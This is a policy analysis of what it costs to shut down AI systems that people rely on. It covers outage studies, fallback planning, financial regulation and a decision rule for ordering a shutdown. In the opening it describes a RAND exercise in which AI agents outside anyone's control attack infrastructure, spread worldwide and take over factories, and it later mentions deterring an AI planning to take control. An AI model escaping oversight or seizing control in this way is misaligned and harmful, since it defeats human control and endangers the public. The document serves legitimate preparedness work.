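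Each session began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

In the first half, participants could not establish who had attacked. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and prepared for a confrontation over Taiwan. But if AI agents were acting by themselves, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks. It could hardly prepare for a confrontation with China and seek its help at the same time, so participants looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences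 of important infrastructure.

They also did not know whether more attacks would follow or which systems were most at risk. When they discussed what to disconnect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Even after they learned that AI agents were responsible, they could not tell what the agents' goals were.

Participants in every session wanted to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. Officials would need to know which robots and control systems were in use and work with the companies that made them, many of them abroad. Some participants wanted physical off switches in the machines, in case the attackers had taken over the software. Others worried about security and civil rights if so many products had them.

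The government also lacked a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and participants noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. Participants wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China for this kind of emergency. Those in one session said they would also need secure communications, because the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could meet the need for a private channel, if the two governments make it work.

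Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. But RAND had written the scenario that way, so this reaction is not evidence that such a crisis is likely. Vermeer helped write both RAND studies, so their similar conclusions are less striking. The exercise is more useful for showing what experienced officials would look for in an emergency and not find.

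Participants had no estimate of the harm their own emergency measures would do. They expected shutdowns to have serious economic and social effects but could not say how serious, and they asked for an analysis of each measure's benefits and side effects.

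## What it costs to stop an AI system people rely on

The officials in RAND's exercise wanted to know how much harm their own shutdowns would do. That depends on how easily users can replace the AI system, not just on how many users it has. Stopping a system with millions of users does little harm if they can all switch to something similar the same day, but stopping one that a few dozen people use may do a lot if nothing else can do its job.

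The US order of June 2026 stopped two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", who could still use the company's older models. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small number of approved partners had it, and they used it to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), no other model does this as well, so the partners could not fully replace it. Any harm would have come from weaknesses that nobody found in time, and counting users would not measure that.

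Most published figures measure use. For example, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7.8 million changes that 185,517 people made to public software projects with Claude's help over 13 months. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, plans to give Claude to 50,000 employees. The US government offers Anthropic's models to its staff through a service called GSA Chat. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers already used AI models at work.

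None of these figures measures dependence. Without Claude, a programmer might have needed ten more minutes to make the same change, or a week, or might never have tried. To measure dependence, researchers have to observe people who lose the system, which usually means waiting for an outage, a ban or a company's decision to withdraw a product.

### Nearly three weeks without the best model

The June order gave researchers a rare chance to measure the effects of a shutdown. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order with 8,908 who had used only an older model, Opus 4.8. The study tracked their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone must accept, or "merge".

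The first group named Fable 5 in 82% of their pull requests while it was available. During the suspension, they named Opus 4.8 in 75%, though it had scored 10.8 percentage points lower on a standard programming test. The switch made almost no difference to the work. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 points higher with Fable 5 than without it, with a margin of error from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The programmers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. In the two weeks after it returned, they named it in only 27% of their pull requests.

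This is the best available measurement of the loss from an ordered shutdown, but it comes from close to the easiest possible case. Nobody had used Fable 5 for more than three days, and the same company offered a good substitute. The merge rate is also a crude measure. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge usually shows only that the person who proposed the change was satisfied with it. Nearly all pull requests were merged, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate.

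The study also leaves out the first weekend, when the disruption was probably worst. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, so customers got almost no warning. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reported that conversations already under way with Fable 5 ended in an error, and that software that called the model stopped getting answers until someone switched it to another model.

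Some of the disruption continued after the model came back. Anthropic had added a stricter filter to satisfy the government, and admitted that the filter blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

### What stops during an outage

AI services already fail regularly. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) recorded failures at 30 technology providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between one hour and a day, for a total of 838 hours. OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. If none of a company's disruptions overlapped, each company had some kind of problem between 5% and 6% of the time, though many of these were partial failures. The average disruption lasted just under three hours at Anthropic and about five at OpenAI. Customers therefore already cope with losing one provider for an afternoon, and a shutdown that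 short would probably do them little more harm.

Wu used the register to study automated trading on Ethereum, a public ledger for cryptocurrency. The ledger records the release of each new trading program and every trade that existing programs make. The number of accounts releasing a new program fell by about a third on the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, and by a similar amount two days later, perhaps because work interrupted at an earlier stage would have been ready by then. Over four days, the total was about 15% below normal, though the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to 31%.

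Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate during outages. Traders use AI to write these programs but not to run them, because the programs decide in milliseconds and a large language model takes seconds to answer. The one exception was forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which were less common during outages for reasons Wu could not establish.

The same distinction applies beyond cryptocurrency. A bank whose helpline sends every question to an AI model would lose the helpline as soon as the model stopped. If a bank's programmers had instead used AI to write its payment software, the bank could keep making payments, but they would be slower to make an urgent repair without the AI's help.

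Ordinary investors use chatbots too. Singapore Management University reports that trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found a similar fall of 5.6% in the volume of shares that small investors traded. The result held on days without company news or major economic announcements. These falls are good evidence that people used ChatGPT to trade, but they only weakly suggest harm, because most of these investors could trade a few hours later and some may have been better off not trading.

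An earlier, longer interruption began in Italy at the end of March 2023, when the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises the study as finding no significant overall change. But ChatGPT was four months old when the block began, and much worse at programming than the models of 2026. Italians could also get round the block by disguising their location.

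Italy's block on ChatGPT did more measurable damage in finance. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which people could buy and sell shares also widened, which made trading more expensive for investors who may never have used ChatGPT.

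In nearly all these cases, people lost one product while its competitors kept running. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a government order could interrupt a company's work unless it had a second model ready to take over. A halt to all frontier models would remove that backup too. The Toronto security researcher Nicolas Papernot told AFP that the costs of stopping AI that businesses and hospitals already depend on would be "enormous", according to RTL Today. That is plausible, but he gave no figure, and one can't be estimated from outages at a single company.

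### Withdrawals on purpose

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on the same day. GPT-5 was better by most tests, but many users were furious because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some had come to treat it as a friend. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it did so the following week.

People missed GPT-4o, but programmers hardly missed Fable 5, the opposite of what test scores had suggested. Whether one model can replace another depends on what people use it for, so a model that writes better code may be a poor replacement for a companion. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By then, it said, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. Users had had six months to switch at their own pace, which made the withdrawal much easier, although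 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still several hundred thousand people.

Later that month the US government tried to stop using all of Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February Donald Trump told all federal agencies to "immediately cease" using the company's technology, but Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) noted that he also announced a six-month phase-out. PBS explained that the six months were for the Pentagon, because the technology was already embedded in military platforms. Most other agencies had to stop at once.

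The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, removed Anthropic from its AI website and its list of approved suppliers the same day. On 26 March a federal court in California temporarily barred the government from carrying out the order. GSA then restored Anthropic's products and said it would offer the models to federal staff again.

Trump was publicly attacking Anthropic and had good reason to demand a quick exit, so the six-month deadline suggests that the Pentagon depended on its models. A civil servant who uses a chatbot to summarise documents can open a different one, but military software built around a particular model needs new connections, new tests and probably new security approvals before it can use another. However, politicians chose the deadline, so it doesn't measure how long switching takes, and the court intervened after 27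 days, too soon to show whether six months would have been enough.

### When a failure spreads

When ordinary software fails, the costs can spread beyond the customers of the company responsible. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft put this at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud failures, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

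In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services including Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks. Amazon fixed the original fault in about three hours but took roughly 15 to restore normal service. Many of the people affected had no contract with Amazon and did not know they relied on it.

A shutdown of an AI model could spread in the same way, through suppliers that use the model without telling their own customers. It should be easier to reverse than the CrowdStrike failure, since the customers' computers would still work and the developer would still have the weights. But both failures were over within days, while an order to stop a dangerous model might last for months.

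### How time and lost skills change the cost

When people expect an AI system to return soon, they often wait for it. Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study was over, and others accepted lower standards, such as sending emails in imperfect English. Preparing materials took one private tutor so much longer that she had to rearrange her schedule or work late. Participants were reluctant to bother colleagues with questions, though some who asked found their colleagues more helpful than the chatbot. Several said they understood their work better when they did it themselves.

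The study recorded participants' experiences but did not measure their output, and it chose them because they relied heavily on chatbots. It may still understate the difficulty of a real shutdown, which could come when people have deadlines. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a programming assignment that week.

In a longer shutdown, people can find other tools and get used to working without AI, so each further day is less disruptive. But postponed work piles up, and some tasks can't be put off. How well people adapt also depends on whether they can still do the work themselves.

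The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four clinics in Poland. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to search the bowel for growths that may become cancer. The clinics introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious areas on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, compared with 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

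If the AI caused the fall in how often doctors found growths without it, switching it off would leave patients worse off than if the clinics had never bought it. The obvious way to estimate the harm of a shutdown would then give too low a figure, because it assumes that removing a system only undoes the improvement measured when it was introduced. In Poland, doctors using AI found growths in 25.3% of the patients they examined. This appeared to be no improvement on the period before the AI was introduced, which would suggest that removing it would do no harm. But the same doctors found growths less often when they worked without the AI after its introduction, and by that comparison removing it would have meant missing growths in about three more patients in every hundred.

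The study was observational, so something else may explain the fall. The patients differed between the two periods, and the clinics' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

Other workers seem to have learned from AI. Wu cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, also from 2025, of customer-support staff whose AI assistant suggested replies. Those who had used the assistant for several months kept working at their faster pace when it went down. The difference may arise because the support staff read good answers all day and could remember them, while the doctors could leave some of the searching to the machine. All ten participants in the Korean study thought chatbots had held back their skills, and one called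 himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". He may be right, but people are poor judges of what they would have learned without chatbots.

The effect on skills could be largest among people who learn a job with AI from the start, because they have no earlier ability to fall back on. As experienced colleagues retire, fewer people are left to teach them.

### A worked example

The following estimate uses invented but plausible numbers. Suppose a group of hospitals holds 2,000 outpatient appointments a day, each lasting 20 minutes. In 60% of them, an AI system listens and drafts the doctor's notes. If the system stops and nothing can replace it, each of those 1,200 appointments takes six minutes longer. The hospitals need another 120 hours of doctors' time every day, which would cost £7,200 in overtime at £60 an hour.

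Doctors can't work overtime indefinitely. If they keep to normal hours, the average appointment takes 23.6 minutes, so they see about 1,695 patients a day and postpone 305. Suppose also that once the AI returns, the hospitals can fit in 100 extra patients a day until they have cleared the queue. If the shutdown lasts *d* days, *b* is the number of patients postponed each day and *r* is the number of extra patients seen each day afterwards, the total time that patients spend waiting is roughly:

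½ × *b* × *d*² × (1 + *b*/*r*)

A one-day shutdown causes about 620 days of waiting in total across all the patients in the queue. A ten-day shutdown causes about 62,000, and the hospitals need another six working weeks to clear the queue. Making the shutdown ten times as long causes a hundred times as much waiting because more patients join the queue and each waits longer.

The cost then depends on how much harm a day's wait does to the average patient:

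| Average harm per patient per day of waiting | One-day shutdown | Ten-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £620 | £62,000 |
| £10 | £6,200 | £620,000 |
| £100 | £62,000 | £6.2 million |

Overtime would cost £7,200 for one day and £72,000 for ten. So at £1 the hospitals might as well let patients wait, and at £100 they should pay for all the overtime they can get.

The assumption about harm from delay matters most. An estimate of doctors' pay is unlikely to be wrong by more than half. If the appointments took 12 extra minutes instead of six, total waiting would increase about 2.7 times. But the harm from a day's wait could easily differ a hundredfold between a routine check of a healed fracture and an appointment for suspected cancer. The hospitals could reduce the average harm by postponing the least urgent patients, if they knew who they were.

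If the hospitals had used the time saved by AI to employ fewer doctors, they might have no spare capacity to see extra patients afterwards, and the queue would never get shorter. If the doctors had not written their own notes for years, they might need more than six extra minutes.

All of this assumes there is no substitute. If the hospitals could switch to a similar system within a day, as most of the programmers who lost Fable 5 did, most of the cost of a long shutdown would disappear. An official should therefore find out which substitutes would remain available during the shutdown before working out wages or minutes.

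### Why a blackout is the wrong comparison

Research on AI disasters gives much larger figures. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* partly to help governments tell serious cases of loss of control from minor ones. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, 12 of them detailed enough to estimate their cost. Two of the 12 involved damage to critical infrastructure. They discuss a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which AI causes blackouts that begin in the United States.

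For about half the scenarios, Stix and colleagues found an existing estimate of the cost of a similar disaster. They made rough calculations for the rest. The costs ranged from $30 billion to about $550 trillion for human extinction. They compared these with a threshold of $1.4 billion for an event that matters to national security, which they based on a 2011 US government risk assessment.

They used economic loss to measure both how many people a disaster hurts and how badly, and how hard the disaster is to interrupt, reasoning that a disaster usually costs more the longer it lasts. This is good enough for sorting disasters into broad groups, but it can't show how the cost of a blackout would change from the first day to the tenth, which somebody planning a shutdown would need to know.

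A blackout stops refrigerators, water pumps, trains and hospital equipment, even for people who have never used AI. An orderly AI shutdown leaves the electricity on, and officials may also be able to warn users, stop the least important services first and restart the model if the shutdown was a mistake. The cost of an AI-caused blackout is therefore an estimate of what a shutdown might prevent, and officials weighing cost against risk should count it as a possible benefit of the shutdown.

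If a power company used AI to balance supply and demand and no longer had staff who could do it themselves, switching off the AI might cause a blackout. In estimating the cost of a shutdown, officials would have to include the cost of a blackout multiplied by the chance that the shutdown would cause one.

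## How services can be prepared to run without the AI

A power company that has kept trained operators and a working manual procedure can switch off its AI without risking a blackout. It needs both in place beforehand, because a shutdown order may come with almost no warning, as it did for Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

### Preparing one organisation

Preparation starts with a list of every place where the organisation uses AI, including products that contain a model chosen by a supplier, but this list is hard to complete. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, describes a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial companies. In the survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they obtained from third parties, compared with 77% for those they had built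 themselves.

Open-weight models are even harder to trace, because a user can download one without a contract or a bill. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It compared them to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Removing that equipment took years and cost billions of dollars.

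The organisation then ranks the functions on its list by how much harm their loss would do, and sets the longest interruption each could tolerate. An invented bank might produce this plan:

| What the AI does | Harm if it stops | Longest tolerable interruption | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks card payments for fraud | Thieves succeed, or the bank blocks honest customers | 15 minutes | Older software with fixed rules |
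| Reviews payments flagged as suspicious | Wages and house purchases arrive late | 1 day | Staff |
| Answers customers' questions | Longer waits on the phone | 3 days | A second supplier's model |
| Helps programmers | Slower software updates | 2 weeks | An earlier model |

A fallback also needs enough capacity. Suppose the AI reviews 10,000 flagged payments a day, and the bank has 40 trained reviewers who can each handle 60, or 2,400 in total. The bank has to decide beforehand which payments to review first, and whether to hold the other 7,600 or let them through unchecked.

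The bank then rehearses the switch by turning the AI off. It might begin with a few minutes at a quiet hour and work up to a full day of manual reviews. A rehearsal can reveal problems that managers would miss by only discussing the plan, such as an expired password. They should time the switch from the moment the AI stops, because a filter that starts in five minutes can still miss a 15-minute limit if staff have to call a meeting before starting it.

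The last step is to check that staff can still do the work. Every month, the bank could have its reviewers handle a sample of cases without the AI and compare their speed and accuracy with earlier results. Aviation has faced the same problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors.

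### What each fallback costs and when it fails

An earlier model from the same company is usually the cheapest fallback, because the customer keeps its contract and connections and pays mainly to test its tasks on both models. In June, software that called Fable 5 got an error message directing it to Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. Anthropic was already using Opus 4.8 to handle Fable 5 users' requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. But an earlier model is no help if the order covers everything the company sells, or if the company has retired that model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

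A second supplier protects against the loss of one company, but the customer needs another contract and security review, and has to test each change on both models. The second supplier may also run out of capacity, because when a popular model stops, its users all turn to the same few competitors.

American banks use Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, which moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives exist, but Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that they lack the capacity to handle all transactions.

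A company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. No developer can withdraw it, but the company has to buy chips that may sit idle until an emergency. The House committee found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. An American company might therefore rely on a Chinese model as its fallback, and the government might want that removed too.

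Conventional software follows fixed rules, such as blocking a card that someone uses in two distant countries within an hour. It costs little to run and keeps working when every AI model stops. A company that uses it still has to protect it against hackers and supply data in a format it can read. It can't do tasks that need judgement or an understanding of language, and fraud rules go out of date as criminals change their methods.

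People can take over the widest range of work, but they are expensive and slow. In March 2019 a cyberattack locked computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Staff kept many plants running by hand, but several days later the worst-hit division was producing only about half its normal output. The attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars. A human fallback also fails when staff have lost the skill, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggests this can happen within months.

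### When two suppliers fail together

A second supplier helps only if it keeps working when the first one stops. Suppose each is unavailable 5% of the time, or 438 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, they will be down together for about 22 hours a year. If a fifth of each supplier's failures come from a cloud company they share, that rises to about 100 hours.

AI suppliers often share a computing provider. Amazon provides computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fault at Amazon could cut a customer off from both. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported in the survey. The three largest companies offering models through an API accounted for 54%.

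A customer should ask each supplier which data centres would serve it. Form3, which processes payments for banks, runs on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

Using several clouds does not help if a government order covers all the suppliers. The June order named only Anthropic's models, but the reason for it could have applied to other companies' models. Officials were worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that no company's safeguards are perfect, and that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Customers could have gone back to older models in that case, but not in a worldwide halt that covered those too.

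In AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), experts convened by the Bank of England noted that failures can also be correlated across firms that use different models. For example, two banks' agents might both act on the same false news report.

### What the rules require

Financial companies have some of the most detailed duties to prepare for disruption. British banks and insurers must identify their important services, set the maximum disruption each can tolerate, and test whether they can stay within it. Regulators gave them until the end of March 2025 to comply. These duties apply whatever causes the disruption, so they cover a payment service that fails because its AI stops working.

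The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to have an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function (Article 28). A company must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its customers. It has to identify alternatives, work out how to move the service and its data, and test the plan. Under Article 30, the contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the company moves.

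A transition period helps when a supplier raises its prices or its service gets worse, but not when a government forbids the supplier to provide the service. Article 28 requires companies to consider a supplier's sudden failure, but a bank whose plan assumed six months of cooperation from its supplier would have been unprepared on 12 June.

Regulators also oversee some suppliers directly. The EU has designated 19 as critical under DORA, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*. The list regulators published in November 2025 did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

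Britain's version is the critical third parties regime. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee complained that the government had not named any companies under it, more than a year after the powers took effect. They wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks*.

Ministers have now done half of this. In July they named the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced. In November they added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but the list contains no company whose main business is developing them. The committee has said the government may need to name specific AI firms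 as the use of their products in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that regulators can make the named companies test how they would cope in severe scenarios and report incidents in stages. But this oversight covers only services to the financial sector, so a hospital using the same cloud gets no direct protection. Banks are still responsible for their own fallbacks.

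Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the US bill introduced in July, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider a rule requiring developers to be able to move operations that depend on a model to "a backup system or an earlier version", according to the US House of Representatives text. The Secretary could decide against it. The bill does not list this move among the actions that an emergency order may include. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could probably order the move anyway, but only if somebody had built the backup. The bill does not require hospitals or banks to have one.

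### How banks became "too big to fail"

Bank regulators have long had the power to close a failing bank, but few people believed they would use it on a large one. In May 1984 depositors were pulling their money out of Continental Illinois, then one of the ten largest banks in the United States. Many smaller banks had deposits there, and regulators feared that those banks would fail too, so they protected all of Continental's depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit, and its other creditors. When a senior official indicated to Congress that regulators would do the same for the 11 largest banks, Congressman Stewart McKinney complained about a new kind of bank, "too big to fail".

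A government wants lenders to believe that it will let a reckless bank fail, because they will then charge that bank more or refuse to lend. But when a large bank is about to collapse, closing it would hurt millions of people who did nothing wrong, and a rescue looks cheaper. Lenders expect this, so they keep lending cheaply. The bank then grows and takes more risks, which makes closing it even more harmful.

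In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. Credit markets seized up, and the next day the Federal Reserve announced a loan of up to $85 billion to save the insurer AIG. Less than three weeks later, Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system. After that, a threat to close another large bank was even harder to believe.

Governments responded by trying to make closure less harmful. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the largest American banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, for going through bankruptcy without a rescue. A bank has to identify the operations the economy can't do without, such as processing payments, and show how they would continue while the rest closed. In April 2016 regulators told five of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, that their plans were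 not credible and had to be improved. Regulators also made the largest banks issue debt that would be written off or converted into shares if the bank failed.

Bank failures in 2023 tested these reforms. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank that morning. Most of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, but that weekend the government guaranteed them all. Few people had thought the bank big enough to endanger the financial system. Its British subsidiary caused much less trouble, because HSBC bought it for £1 that weekend without public money.

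Credit Suisse was a better test of the plans because it was one of about 30 banks worldwide for which regulators had designed the strictest rules. On 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with large public guarantees, instead of using the resolution plan they had prepared. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, later concluded that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the plan. But Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said doing so would probably have caused an international financial crisis.

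So officials may not use a workable plan if they don't trust it to work when the whole system is at risk. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank also shows that they may have little time to act, and that a medium-sized company can matter much more than expected.

When one bank fails, people may rush to take their money out of others, but losing one AI model gives them no reason to abandon its competitors. The incentives are similar to those in banking, though. A business that thinks no government would dare switch off a popular model has little reason to pay for a fallback, and every business without one makes a shutdown more harmful.

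### Whether preparation makes officials readier to act

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the country can withstand it. He gives priority to food, medicine and electricity, which his most severe measures would interrupt. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings. He also thinks a believable threat might deter an AI system planning to take control, though nobody can yet test this. His argument about leaders does not apply to automatic circuit breakers, which act without anyone's authorisation, but preparation would still reduce the harm they did.

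RAND's Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI accidents will become a normal part of life. He wants infrastructure operators to keep older or manual ways of working, even if these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. He also wants data centres to be able to stop one customer's AI without cutting off the rest.

Jackson points out that such preparations usually work even when no one knows who caused an incident. A hospital can go back to paper records whether the culprit is a foreign government, a criminal or an AI agent acting on its own. This would have helped the officials in RAND's 2025 exercise, who could not tell who had attacked them.

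Neither author has direct evidence that prepared leaders act sooner. The June order is weakly consistent with the idea, since the US government stopped two models that most customers could replace, but there is no evidence that this influenced the decision. The Credit Suisse case suggests that preparation may not be enough. Leaders who are more willing to act in a real emergency will also be more willing to act on a false alarm, so good fallbacks make it more important that companies can challenge an order quickly.

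### Cost, skipped drills and fading skills

A company that pays for idle chips or extra staff has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Jackson replies that preparation can pay for itself. In his example, a country with slightly better preparation has 5% lower costs from AI accidents than its rival. If AI brings each country benefits of 100 and accidents cost the rival 98, the rival gains 2 and the better-prepared country gains 6.9. The 5% is an assumption, and the advantage disappears if the preparations cost 4.9 or more.

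Jackson also recalls a concern from research after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that companies might not protect themselves if they expected their neighbours' failures to harm them anyway. Part of the benefit of a fallback goes to the public, because it makes a shutdown easier to order. Companies left to themselves will therefore probably spend too little on fallbacks, which gives regulators a reason to require them. Ranking functions by harm keeps the expense down. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important to the business.

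Even where rules exist, many companies skip the drills. Firms in the survey described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority had tested their exit plans. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed answers came from 105 firms and may not represent the whole sector. Still, managers have a reason to postpone a drill, since it inconveniences customers today to prevent something that may never happen. Regulators could learn more by asking for the date and result of the last real switch than by asking for a copy of the plan.

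A fallback that passes its test can also stop working later. Members of the Bank of England's group noted that suppliers often change their AI systems at short notice, so a backup that once matched the main system may not match it a few months later. Human skill is hardest to preserve when the AI works well, because staff then get the least practice.

The invented bank could have its reviewers handle 5% of flagged payments by hand, which would occupy about eight of the 40 each day. If they took turns, all 40 would keep their skills up. But reviewing every flagged payment would take 167 people, and if the bank has let the others go, it can't rehire them on the evening an order arrives.

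## How to weigh dependence against control

An official deciding whether to stop an AI system has to compare the harm a shutdown will cause with the harm the system might cause if it keeps running. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such choices. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) explains that, if the forecast probabilities are reliable, a council should salt its roads whenever the chance of ice is at least the cost of salting divided by the loss from untreated ice. If salting costs £10,000 and ice on untreated roads would cost £200,000, the council should salt when the chance of ice is 5% or more.

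The same reasoning works for AI with one addition. A shutdown may come too late or miss some copies, so officials also have to estimate how much of the loss it would prevent. They should stop the system when

p × e × L > C

Here p is the chance of a disaster if the system keeps running, L is the loss the disaster would cause, e is the share of that loss a shutdown would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. The lowest chance of disaster that justifies a shutdown is therefore

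p* = C / (e × L)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would cost £500 billion and a shutdown would prevent 80% of it, or £400 billion.

| Cost of stopping | Chance of disaster that justifies a shutdown |
|---|---|
| £2 billion | 0.5% |
| £10 billion | 2.5% |
| £100 billion | 25% |

The possible disaster is the same in every row. But a country with good fallbacks should act on a 1-in-200 chance of it, while one that can barely manage without the system has to tolerate a risk of up to 1 in 4.

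Engineers deciding when to close a weak bridge face a similar calculation. In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026), the warning threshold depends heavily on the costs assigned to deaths, rebuilding and traffic delays. Because a collapse usually costs far more than a closure, the model triggers warnings while the risk is still fairly low. Officials could likewise act early on an AI system if stopping it caused little loss.

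The rule shows only whether a shutdown is better than doing nothing. Suppose officials could instead disable the system's most dangerous ability, which would cost £2 billion and prevent 60% of the loss. At a 5% chance of disaster, the full shutdown has an expected net benefit of £10 billion, and the partial one has £13 billion. The full shutdown is better only if the chance of disaster is above 8%.

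### How dependence grows

Stopping an AI system tends to get harder the longer people use it, because they drop other suppliers, redesign how they work and forget how to do the tasks themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models this in financial markets, where traders' judgement gets worse while they rely on AI. In the model, after long, heavy use, moving away from AI takes more favourable conditions than adopting it did. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) predicts a point beyond which a society that has lost a skill can't recover it through policy alone. Existing evidence supports the rates of skill loss in the second model, but nobody has yet confirmed that such a point exists.

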